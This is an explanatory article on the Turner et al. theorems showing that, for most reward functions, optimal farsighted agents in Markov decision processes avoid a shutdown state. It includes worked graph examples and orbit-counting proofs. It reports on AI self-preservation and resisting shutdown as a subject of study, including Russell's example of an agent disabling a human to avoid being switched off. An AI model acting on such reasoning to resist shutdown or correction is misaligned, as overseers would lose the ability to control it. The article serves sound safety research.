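# Why farsighted optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown: theorems on recurrent cycles in Markov decision processes

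## Markov decision processes, discounting and the question of shutdown

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices, each of which affects both the reward it collects and the situation it faces next. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward. It is also the setting for a group of theorems about an idealised agent that pursues its goal without error and gives the distant future nearly the same weight as the present. For most goals one could assign to such an agent, the best plan avoids any one particular dead end, provided there are enough other places to end up. Researchers usually model shutdown as a dead end, so the theorems bear on an old worry in AI safety that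 a capable machine would resist being turned off whatever its goal.

### States, policies and rewards

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent is in one of a finite number of states at each step and picks one of a finite number of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the shutdown theorems, illustrates MDPs with the video game Pac-Man in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where the state is the whole game screen. If every action has only one possible outcome, the MDP is deterministic, and one can draw it as a graph with a dot for each state and an arrow for each move.

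A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the agent's entire history or involve randomness. The simplest policies, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) calls stationary and deterministic, assign one action to each state. A finite MDP has only finitely many such policies.

The reward function represents the agent's goal. Grand-Clément attaches rewards to a state, an action and the state that follows. The shutdown theorems use a simpler version, in which each state has a single reward that the agent receives for every step it spends there. The theorems fix the states, actions and transitions (a "rewardless MDP") and let the reward function vary, so one can compare agents with different goals in the same environment.

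### Discounting

Most MDPs run for ever, so the rewards need some rule of addition that gives a finite total. The standard rule multiplies each reward by a discount factor, written γ, once for every step of delay. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and R is the reward function, the discounted value of that path is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

with γ at least 0 and below 1. Where chance plays a part, one takes the expected value of the sum.

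Suppose the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.5 the discounted total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the first reward makes up half of it. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, so the first reward contributes only a hundredth, and a poor start hardly matters if high rewards follow and last. An agent with γ close to 1 is farsighted in this sense, and its total depends almost entirely on the states it ends up repeating.

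Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which policies are best. A reward of zero is therefore high if all the other rewards are negative and low if they are all positive.

### Optimal policies

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value. Grand-Clément proves that every finite MDP with γ below 1 has a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and is optimal from every starting state, so the agent gains nothing from memory or randomising.

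The proof runs through the Bellman equation. Write v(s) for the best value obtainable from state s. In a deterministic MDP with rewards on states, the equation reads

v(s) = R(s) + γ × (the largest v among the states the agent can reach in one step).

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation turns any table of guessed values into a new table. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their outputs differ by at most γd, so repeating the procedure brings all guesses towards one table, which is the only solution. A policy that always moves to a successor with the largest v earns exactly these values, and no policy can earn more. Suppose an agent follows any policy for n steps and then receives the value v of the state it has reached. By the Bellman equation, its discounted total is at most v of the starting state. Discounting shrinks the contribution of everything after step n towards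 zero as n grows, so the same bound holds if the agent follows the policy forever.

The argument fails at γ = 1 because the sum of rewards can grow without bound. Results about extremely farsighted agents use average reward per step instead.

### The claim that almost any goal favours staying on

The worry about shutdown predates the theorems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". In the accompanying talk, posted as *AGI 08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers are very careful. Omohundro (2016) later condensed the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess has a reason to stay on, even if nobody builds in a wish to survive.

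The same reasoning applies beyond chess. Turner lists three unrelated goals (making paperclips, turning a webcam's pixels blue, and making people look happy) and observes that an agent would serve each of them by resisting shutdown. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.

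In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad breaks the argument into three steps: staying in existence helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. He objects to the move from the first step to the second, because agents can have many goals at once and a means that serves one may conflict with another. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him with many of his own aims, but that he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

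An MDP closes this gap by stipulation. The reward function already includes everything that matters to the agent, even its scruples, so no other considerations bear on which policy is optimal. But Thorstad's doubt then returns as a question about which reward functions a real system would have.

### The objection from human instinct

Another objection is that the idea projects human psychology onto machines. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection produced it. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so they can be intelligent without an urge to survive, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

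The article set off a public argument, recorded in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, answered with an MDP in which the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the environment has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button, even though no one gave the agent a survival instinct.

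This seems right as a reply to the charge of anthropomorphism, but "however small" needs a condition. Suppose pressing the button takes one step, and an agent that doesn't press it loses the coffee to shutdown with probability p. Going straight for the coffee multiplies its value by 1 − p, while pressing first multiplies it by the discount factor γ, so pressing first is better only if γ is greater than 1 − p. For a 1% risk of shutdown, γ has to exceed 0.99. Russell's conclusion holds for any risk, however small, only if pressing the button takes no time or the agent does not discount.

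LeCun said that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. He also thought people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it or no way to add them later. Zador asked who had decided that disabling the human was the optimal solution. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly natural. Russell replied that it was optimal in the MDP he had defined.

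Russell and Zador were addressing different questions. Russell had shown that a harmless-looking goal can make it optimal to prevent shutdown, which takes only one example. Zador questioned how typical that example is, and no single MDP with a single reward function can settle that. Turner concludes much the same in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, where he argues that the two sides should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal in a fixed environment, given some beliefs about what the agent's objective might be.

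In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that certain symmetries in an MDP make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep options open and, when the agent maximises average reward, to head for the larger of two similar sets of long-run cycles. They concluded that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. They first posted the paper in 2019 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021.

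Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already argued formally that the great majority of goals favour control over the future, but they assumed that the goals depend on "resources". Turner and his co-authors dropped that assumption and allowed any assignment of numbers to states. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs, and only the final outcome has value.

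### A six-state example

A small graph illustrates the problem. It has six states (Start, Off, L1, L2, R1 and R2), and all moves are deterministic. The graph is adapted from the environment that Turner and colleagues use throughout their paper.

| From | The agent can move to |
| --- | --- |
| Start | Off, L1 or R1 |
| Off | Off |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R2 or R1 |

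To draw it, put Start in the middle with Off below it, the L pair on the left and the R pair on the right. Three arrows leave Start, one each to Off, L1 and R1, and none comes back. Arrows run both ways between L1 and L2, and both ways between R1 and R2. Finally, draw a loop from a state to itself at Off, L1, R1 and R2. That makes eleven arrows. (The original has an extra entry state on each side. Leaving these out shortens the paths by a step and does not change where the agent can end up.)

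Off stands for shutdown and is a terminal state, meaning that no action leaves it. The agent can also stay in L1, R1 or R2 for ever, but it does not have to. Turner and colleagues call any state where the agent can stay for ever a 1-cycle, so Off counts as one too. L2 is not a 1-cycle, because an agent that reaches it must go back to L1 on the next step. The first move is irreversible, so an agent that goes left or right can never reach the other side or Off.

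With one action per arrow, there are 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 24 lookup-table policies. From Start, they produce only six different paths, because a policy's instructions for the right-hand side don't affect an agent that has gone left. One path goes to Off. On the left, the agent can stay at L1 or alternate between L1 and L2. On the right, it can stay at R1, move on to R2 and stay there, or alternate between the two.

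We can now add a reward function that gives 1 in R2, 0.6 in Off and 0 in the other states. The agent keeps receiving 0.6 at every step after shutdown, just as it would keep receiving the reward of any other state it stayed in. At γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation gives Off a value of 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 and R2 a value of 10. R1 is one step before R2, so its value is 9. Start is one step before both Off and R1, so from there shutting down is worth 5.4 and going right is worth 8.1, and the optimal policy goes right. At γ = 0.5, shutting down is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.5, so the optimal policy shuts the agent down, because discounting over the extra step to R2 outweighs R2's higher reward. The two choices tie at γ = 0.6.

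If the two rewards are swapped, so that Off carries 1 and R2 carries 0.6, going to Off is optimal at every positive discount factor. The graph alone therefore does not make shutdown a bad choice for every goal. Any general tendency to avoid Off has to be established by counting the reward functions for which avoiding it is optimal, and for a farsighted agent that count depends on where the six paths lead in the long run.

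## Recurrent state distributions: what a policy amounts to in the long run

One can compare the six paths out of Start before choosing a reward function. When rewards depend only on states, a path's value depends only on how often and how soon it visits each state. The path's visit distribution lists these visits as a discounted count for each state. As the discount factor approaches 1, a rescaled version of this list converges to the recurrent state distribution (RSD), which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The theorem behind the shutdown result compares sets of RSDs.

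### Counting visits

Write e(s) for the indicator of state s, a list with one entry per state that has a 1 for s and a 0 for every other state. An agent that follows a fixed policy produces one indicator at each step. Discount them, take expected values in case chance plays a part, and add them up:

f = E[e(s₀)] + γE[e(s₁)] + γ²E[e(s₂)] + …

A policy's visit distribution from a starting state gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. For example, a policy that goes right from Start, moves on to R2 and stays there visits Start at step 0, R1 at step 1 and R2 at every later step. The counts are therefore 1 for Start, γ for R1 and γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ) for R2, with 0 for the other three states. At γ = 0.9, the counts for Start, R1 and R2 are 1, 0.9 and 8.1.

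The entries of f add up to 10, as they would for any policy when γ = 0.9. The agent is always in exactly one state, so the entries of each expected indicator add up to 1, and the entries of f add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

The value of the policy is the sum of each state's count times its reward. This is the dot product f·r, where r lists the rewards. It equals the discounted sum of rewards, grouped by state instead of by time. With a reward of 1 in R2, 0.6 in Off and 0 elsewhere, the path to R2 is worth 8.1. The path to Off has counts of 1 for Start and 9 for Off, so it is worth 5.4. Both values match those from the Bellman equation.

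Grouping the terms by state separates the environment from the goal. The rewardless MDP determines which visit distributions are available, and the reward function determines only which of them has the largest dot product with the reward vector.

The idea is much older than the theorem. Turner and colleagues call it the "well-known dual formulation" of value, and Wang, Bowling and Schuurmans (2007), in *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the standard algorithms of the field around it. They multiply the counts by 1 − γ, so that the entries add up to 1 and form an ordinary probability distribution. For a fixed policy these shares obey a balance condition:

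share of s = (1 − γ) × (1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0) + γ × (total share moving into s)

On the path to R2 at γ = 0.9, the shares are 0.1 for Start, 0.09 for R1 and 0.81 for R2. R1 receives all of Start's share, discounted to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. R2 receives R1's share and, through its loop, its own, discounted to 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.81. If one assigns shares to state-action pairs instead, the condition covers every policy at once, and finding the best policy becomes a linear programme (maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints) that doesn't include the value function.

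Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) is the usual reference for this material. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, cites it for the result that one can compute a policy's visit counts and derive a policy from those counts.

### Letting the discount factor approach 1

The raw counts grow without limit as γ approaches 1, but the shares do not. For the path to R2 they behave as follows.

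| γ | Start | R1 | R2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.998001 |

As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ)f approaches 1 at R2 and 0 at every other state. The agent visits Start and R1 only once each, so their counts never exceed 1, and multiplying them by 1 − γ takes them to 0. The count for R2 grows as fast as 1 − γ shrinks, so their product approaches 1. This limit is the policy's RSD from Start. Its entries are nonnegative and still add up to 1.

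A state is recurrent under a policy if an agent that starts there is certain to return to it, and transient otherwise. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) lists the textbook facts about the limit, including that transient states always have a share of exactly zero. The balance condition makes this plausible. At γ = 1 the term for the starting state disappears, so each state's share must equal the share moving into it. No arrow leads into Start, so its share is zero. R1's share is then zero too, because under this policy only Start leads to it.

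In a deterministic MDP, one can read the RSD off the graph. There are finitely many states and the policy always takes the same action in each, so the agent eventually returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats the same cycle forever. If the cycle has k states, each gets a share of 1/k, so the single state in a 1-cycle gets a share of 1.

When chance is involved, it is less obvious that the limit exists. Turner and colleagues cite Puterman for its existence, but their own lemmas contain a short argument. For a fixed policy, each visit count is one polynomial in γ divided by another, because the counts solve a system of linear equations. No count can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so in lowest terms the fraction's denominator contains the factor 1 − γ at most once. Multiplying by 1 − γ cancels that factor and leaves an expression with a finite value at γ = 1.

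The policy that goes left and alternates between L1 and L2 puts the agent in L1 at odd steps and in L2 at even steps, starting from step 1. The discounted counts are γ/(1 − γ²) for L1 and γ²/(1 − γ²) for L2. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives γ/(1 + γ) and γ²/(1 + γ), which both tend to one half as γ approaches 1. The chance of finding the agent in L1 at step t alternates between 1 and 0, so it never converges, but the fraction of the first t steps spent in L1 also tends to one half. The discounted limit and the time-average limit agree for every fixed policy in a finite MDP, so an RSD can be read as a share of time. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the standard results hold even for processes that cycle like this.

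An RSD contains no information about the order in which the agent visits states. Suppose L1 has a reward of 1 and L2 has a reward of 0. If we swap the two rewards, the agent gets its first reward a step later, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted value from Start falls from about 49.75 to 49.25, but the long-run average is still one half. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (2026) treats this as a defect of average reward, because it reduces a repeating pattern of rewards to a single number. Ignoring order is convenient for the shutdown theorem, because the difference between the two discounted values never exceeds 0.5, while the values themselves grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

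### The six RSDs from Start

Each of the six paths from Start has its own RSD.

| What the agent does | RSD | A reward function for which it is the only best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuts down | Off: 1 | 1 in Off, 0 elsewhere |
| Stays at L1 | L1: 1 | 1 in L1, 0 elsewhere |
| Alternates on the left | L1: ½, L2: ½ | 1 in L2, 0 elsewhere |
| Stays at R1 | R1: 1 | 1 in R1, 0 elsewhere |
| Moves on to R2 and stays | R2: 1 | 1 in R2, 0 elsewhere |
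| Alternates on the right | R1: ½, R2: ½ | None |

If d is an RSD and r is the vector of rewards, the dot product d·r is the average reward per step that the agent earns in the long run. An RSD is non-dominated if some reward function gives it a strictly higher average reward than every other RSD available from the same state. The RSD in the last row of the table is dominated, because alternating between R1 and R2 earns the average of their rewards, and staying in the state with the higher reward always earns at least as much.

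Alternating between L1 and L2 also earns the average of two states' rewards, but it is non-dominated because the agent cannot stay in L2. If L2 is the only state with a reward, alternating earns half that reward per step on average, and every other option earns nothing. The two sides differ only in the loop at R2. Without that loop, alternating on the right would also be non-dominated.

Each RSD corresponds to a point in space. The dominated one lies halfway between "always R1" and "always R2", and the other five are corners of the shape that the six points span. A weighted sum of the coordinates can have its unique maximum at any corner but nowhere else, so in general the non-dominated RSDs are the corners.

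1-cycles pass the test in other graphs too. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can be certain of ending up in a state x and staying there for ever, the RSD "always x" is non-dominated. Suppose x has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, so that "always x" earns 1 per step. Any other RSD has non-negative entries that add up to 1, so its entry for x is below 1 and it earns less. The proof applies to Off as it does to any other 1-cycle.

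For any reward function, at least one of the best RSDs is non-dominated, so leaving out the dominated ones never lowers the best achievable average. If several RSDs tie for the best, a very slight change to the rewards can make one of them the unique best, which means it is non-dominated by definition.

Turner and colleagues contrast their strict definition of non-domination with an earlier one by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, who worked on MDPs with uncertain rewards and counted a visit distribution as non-dominated if it is optimal for some reward function in a given set. If that set includes a reward function that gives every state the same reward, every visit distribution is optimal for that function and therefore counts as non-dominated.

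The same definition applies to discounted visit distributions, except that the strict win may happen at any discount factor between 0 and 1. Alternating on the right also fails this version of the definition. At γ = 0.9, its visit counts equal 10/19 of the counts for moving to R2 plus 9/19 of the counts for staying at R1, so its value always lies between the values of those two.

### When chance decides the cycle

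The graph so far has no randomness, and each of its RSDs is a single cycle. We now add a seventh state, Toss, with an arrow from Start. An agent in Toss has no choice. It moves to L1 or R1, each with probability one half, and cannot come back.

Consider a policy that goes to Toss, alternates between L1 and L2 if it lands on the left, and moves to R2 and stays there if it lands on the right. Half of the probability ends up split equally between L1 and L2, and the other half ends up in R2, so the RSD is one quarter L1, one quarter L2 and one half R2. This RSD mixes two recurrent classes, which are sets of states that the agent never leaves after entering and in which it keeps visiting every state. *Solving generic nonarchimedean semidefinite programs using stochastic game algorithms* (2016) states the general rule that the average payoff from a transient state is the sum of the classes' average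 payoffs, each weighted by the probability of reaching that class.

No single run of this policy visits states in the long-run proportions given by its RSD. If R2 has a reward of 1 and the other states have 0, half of all runs earn a long-run average of 1 per step and the other half earn 0. The product d·r is one half, which is the expected long-run reward per step before the coin flip.

As long as Start also has its direct arrows to L1 and R1, this mixture is dominated, because it lies halfway between two RSDs that the agent could have chosen instead. The policy's visit distribution, however, is non-dominated. If the reward is 1 in Toss and 0 elsewhere, going to Toss is strictly better than every path that avoids it, at any positive discount factor, because the agent collects γ instead of nothing. Several ways of continuing from Toss tie under this reward function, but a small extra reward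 in L2 and a slightly larger one in R2 break the tie in favor of the policy above. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner uses a similar random transition to show that a non-dominated visit distribution can have a dominated RSD. He conjectures that this cannot happen in a deterministic MDP.

If we remove the arrows from Start to L1 and R1, the agent can only go to Off or Toss. The RSDs from Start are then "always Off" and six mixtures, one for each combination of the two ways to behave on the left and the three on the right. Five of these seven are non-dominated: "always Off" and the four mixtures that don't involve alternating between R1 and R2. L1, R1 and R2 are still 1-cycles, but no policy from Start is certain to reach any of them, so "always L1" is no longer an RSD of Start. This is why the proof about 1-cycles requires a policy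 that is certain to reach the cycle. Turner gives a four-state example of the same effect. An agent already in the third state can stay there forever, but an agent in the first can only get an even split between the third and fourth states or end up in the fourth permanently.

### Average reward and average-optimal policies

The average reward of a policy is its expected total reward over the first T steps, divided by T, in the limit as T grows. The survey *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) calls it the gain and cites Puterman for the fact that the limit exists whenever the MDP is finite and the policy stationary. The average reward equals d·r. The discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ tends to the same number as γ approaches 1, because that product is (1 − γ)f·r and (1 − γ)f tends to d.

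A policy is average-optimal if its RSD has the highest possible d·r from every state. This example uses the original six states, with a reward of 1 in R2, 0.6 in Off and 0 elsewhere. From Start, moving to R2 and staying earns an average of 1, shutting down earns 0.6, alternating between R1 and R2 earns 0.5, and the remaining three options earn 0. Two of the 24 policies are average-optimal. Both go right from Start, move from R1 to R2 and stay there. They differ only at L1, where both moves lead to an average of 0.

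If the reward of R1 is instead −1,000, moving through R1 to R2 is still average-optimal, because the agent incurs the penalty only once and a single penalty does not change an average over infinitely many steps. The same holds for a path to the best cycle of any finite length and with any finite total penalty. At γ = 0.9, however, the path through R1 is worth −891.9, against 5.4 for shutting down, so an agent with that discount factor would choose Off. Whether an agent with γ just below 1 ends up in the same RSD as an average-optimal one needs a separate argument.

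An average-optimal agent at Start therefore compares only five numbers, one for each non-dominated RSD:

R(Off), R(L1), ½(R(L1) + R(L2)), R(R1), R(R2)

The agent shuts down if R(Off) is the largest of these values. The reward of Start doesn't affect this choice, and the reward of L2 matters only through its average with L1. Suppose Off has a reward of 0.6, L2 has 1, and R1 and R2 have 0. If L1 has a reward of 0.1, alternating between L1 and L2 earns an average of 0.55, so the agent shuts down even though L2 has the highest reward in the environment. If L1 has 0.3, alternating earns 0.65 and the agent goes left.

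## Permuting rewards: what "most reward functions" means

Saying that most reward functions lead an average-optimal agent away from Off requires comparing the reward functions that make Off best with those that don't. Both sets are infinite, and counting can't show that one is larger, because their members can be paired off with none left over. A probability distribution over reward functions would give each set a size, but the sizes would depend on the distribution, and it is easy to write down one that favours Off.

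Turner and colleagues define "most" without choosing a probability distribution over reward functions. They sort the reward functions into finite groups and say "most" only if no group has more functions that count against the claim than for it.

### Orbits and involutions

A permutation φ of the states sends each state to a state, with no two sent to the same one. Applying φ to a reward function R gives a new reward function φ·R, in which state φ(s) has the reward that s had under R. This only rearranges the rewards among the states. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions that can be produced from R by permuting the states.

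If six states all have different rewards, the orbit has 6! = 720 members. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller. A reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other five gives an orbit with six members, and the same reward everywhere gives an orbit with one. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so the orbits divide the infinite set of reward functions into groups of at most 720.

An involution is a permutation that restores the original arrangement when applied twice. It swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. For example, exchanging L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 is an involution. Moving Off's reward to R1, R1's to R2 and R2's to Off is not, because it must be applied three times to restore the original rewards.

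### Counting votes within an orbit

Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as "voting" on a comparison. Take two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as b(R), the best long-run average the agent can get by staying on, and a(R), the average it gets from shutting down. By their definition, b is at least a for most reward functions if, in every orbit,

(number of members with b > a) ≥ (number of members with b < a).

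As a small example, we can remove the left side of the graph, so that the agent can only end up in Off, R1 or R2. (Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated, so we can ignore it.) We can assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to these three states in six ways. The last two columns give the row that results from swapping the reward of Off with that of R1 or R2.

| Row | Off | R1 | R2 | Best state | Swap Off and R1 | Swap Off and R2 |
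| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Off | Row 3 | Row 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Off | Row 4 | Row 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | R1 | Row 1 | Row 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | R1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | R2 | Row 6 | Row 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | R2 | Row 5 | Row 1 |

Off is best in two rows and a live state is best in the other four, so staying on is best twice as often as shutting down. Any three different rewards give the same result, because only their order matters. Start also has a reward, which makes the full orbit larger but doesn't affect the choice. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, six for each reward that Start can have, and staying on is best in four of each six.

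Each swap turns both Off rows into rows where a live state is best, but neither swap turns every row where a live state is best into an Off row. For example, swapping Off and R1 in row 5 gives row 6, where R2 is still best.

### Why one permutation is enough

Listing every reward function in an orbit soon becomes impractical, since ten states with different rewards already have 3,628,800 arrangements. Turner and colleagues use a lemma that makes the list unnecessary. If a single permutation φ turns every reward function that favours option A into one that favours option B, then in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour B as favour A.

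The proof starts with any orbit. Applying φ to each member that favours A gives a member of the same orbit that favours B. Different members give different results because φ can be undone. The orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour B as members that favour A. In the table, swapping Off and R1 sends rows 1 and 2 to rows 3 and 4, so at least as many rows favour staying on as favour shutting down. Rows 5 and 6 also favour staying on.

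The proof doesn't compute any optimal policies, and the size of the rewards doesn't matter. What it needs is a suitable φ. Turner and colleagues find one by comparing sets of options. They say that a set B contains a copy of a set A if some involution maps every option in A to an option in B. Write best(A, R) for the highest value available in A under the reward function R. If R favours A, then

best(A, φ·R) ≤ best(B, R) < best(A, R) ≤ best(B, φ·R).

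The middle inequality restates that R favours A. The right one holds because φ maps each option in A to an option in B that has the same value under φ·R as the original has under R. The left one holds because φ is its own inverse, so each option in A has the same value under φ·R as its image in B has under R. Together, the first and last terms show that φ·R favours B, as the lemma requires. For row 1 and the swap of Off with R2, the four numbers are 0 ≤ 1 < 3 ≤ 3.

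If φ is not its own inverse, the inequality on the left can fail, and some reward functions may then no longer favor B. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies, P, Q and T, each of which leads randomly to one of three terminal states.

| Terminal state | Probability under P | Under Q | Under T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| y | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| z | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

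Moving each probability down one state, and the last one to the top, turns P into Q, but no involution does. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, each policy's expected reward is its probability of reaching that state, and Q beats P in two of the three arrangements (when the reward of 1 is at y or z). If one state has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, each comparison reverses, so P beats Q in two of the three. Neither policy is therefore at least as good as the other for most reward functions, even though they have the same three probabilities.

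### What the definition leaves open

An option needs only half of the non-tied reward functions in each orbit to satisfy the definition, although "most" usually means more than half. In the table of six rows, Off has a higher reward than R1 in rows 1, 2 and 5, and a lower one in rows 3, 4 and 6. This even split satisfies the definition in both directions, so each option is at least as good as the other "for most reward functions". To rule out the case where every orbit splits evenly, Turner and colleagues often also prove that the reverse statement is false. That requires a strict majority in only one orbit, so other orbits can still split evenly.

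The comparisons also hold only two at a time. R1 is at least as good as Off for most reward functions, and R2 is at least as good as R1 for most reward functions, but only one of the six rows has the order Off, R1, R2 from worst to best. Turner and colleagues likewise warn that, under their measure of how much power a state gives an agent, the orbit members for which the terminal state ranks below the left side need not be the ones for which the left side ranks below the right.

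The comparisons are sometimes circular. If we apply the definition only to reward functions that are 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, Q beats P by two votes to one, T beats Q by two to one, and P beats T by two to one. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with reward functions in place of voters.

Ties count for neither side. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 can be assigned to Off, R1 and R2 in three ways. Staying on is strictly better when Off has the 0, and Off ties with a live state in the other two cases. The count is therefore 1 to 0 in favor of staying on, yet an agent that shut down whenever it was indifferent would do so in two cases out of three. Turner and colleagues have a lemma showing that if B is at least as good as A for most reward functions, then B is strictly better or tied in at least half of every orbit. If all the rewards are equal, the orbit's only member is a tie, and the definition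 holds because the count is 0 to 0.

Every member of an orbit also counts equally. Turner and colleagues note that some members may be more likely than others in practice, and Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that what matters is which members designers would choose.

Still, the requirement that no orbit contain a majority of exceptions is strong. A result that held for half of all reward functions overall could fail for a whole family of goals, such as those with one large reward and many small ones. Here that family consists of complete orbits, so the claim must hold within it too.

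### Distributions over reward functions

Turner and colleagues state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, so it covers uncertainty about an agent's goal. A single reward function is the special case in which one function has probability 1. Permuting a distribution means drawing a reward function from it and then permuting that function. The orbit of a distribution contains every distribution that can be obtained this way, and each counts once. For each distribution, one might compare the probability that shutting down is optimal with the probability that staying on is.

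Suppose we believe that the reward of Off lies between 2 and 3 and the rewards of R1 and R2 lie between 0 and 1, with every value in each range equally likely. Shutting down is then certain to be optimal. Ignoring Start, the orbit of this belief has three members, which differ in which state has the high range. Staying on is optimal for the two members that give the high range to R1 or R2, and shutting down is optimal for the third, which is our original belief. The result is about rearranged versions of a belief and doesn't show whether the original belief was reasonable.

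The gap disappears if rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution. Rearranging the states then leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. If at least as many members satisfy an inequality as violate it, that one member must satisfy it. Turner and colleagues prove that any inequality that holds for most distributions therefore holds for IID rewards. For example, if B contains a copy of A, B is at least as likely as A to contain the best option.

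In the example with Off, R1 and R2, each of three IID draws from a continuous distribution is equally likely to be the largest, so shutting down is optimal with probability 1/3 and staying on with probability 2/3. The lemma gives only the inequality between these probabilities. The rewards don't have to be independent. If a die roll picks one of the six rows of the table, any two rewards determine the third, but rearranging the rewards still leaves the distribution unchanged, so the same argument applies.

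The theorems on power-seeking originally covered only IID reward distributions, and counting over orbits extended them to arbitrary distributions. Turner and colleagues also use IID distributions to show that a reverse statement is false. Permuting the states leaves an IID distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. If staying on is strictly more likely to be optimal under that one distribution, the reverse statement fails for the whole orbit.

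### Larger majorities

The lemma uses one permutation and gives a bare majority, even in an environment with thousands of live states. Turner and colleagues suspected that richer environments would favour power-seeking more strongly, and asked whether a million suitable involutions would guarantee a stronger incentive than one.

More involutions produce a larger majority only if they swap Off with different states. In an environment with fourteen states besides Off and R1, more than two million involutions swap Off with R1, because they can rearrange the other fourteen in so many ways. But they all exchange the same two rewards, so in every orbit exactly as many reward functions favor Off as favor R1.

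Turner set out the idea in a 2021 blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. In its main example, an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If candy is strictly best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes waiting best, and so does swapping those of candy and the hug. The two swaps give different reward functions, so for each reward function that favors candy, at least two favor waiting. In general, if the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller one, it is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit.

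Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proved a general version that doesn't require the agent to be optimal. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter and returns the probability that the agent chooses something from A or from B. For a reward maximiser, the parameter is the reward function. They call the rule n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations that satisfy three conditions:

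- Each permutation turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new parameters belong to the set of parameters under consideration.
- Two different permutations never give the same result, even when applied to different parameters that favour A.

They prove that if a rule is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit the parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. The proof extends the earlier count. If k members of an orbit favour A, each of the n permutations turns them into k members that favour B. The third condition keeps these n batches from overlapping, so at least nk members favour B.

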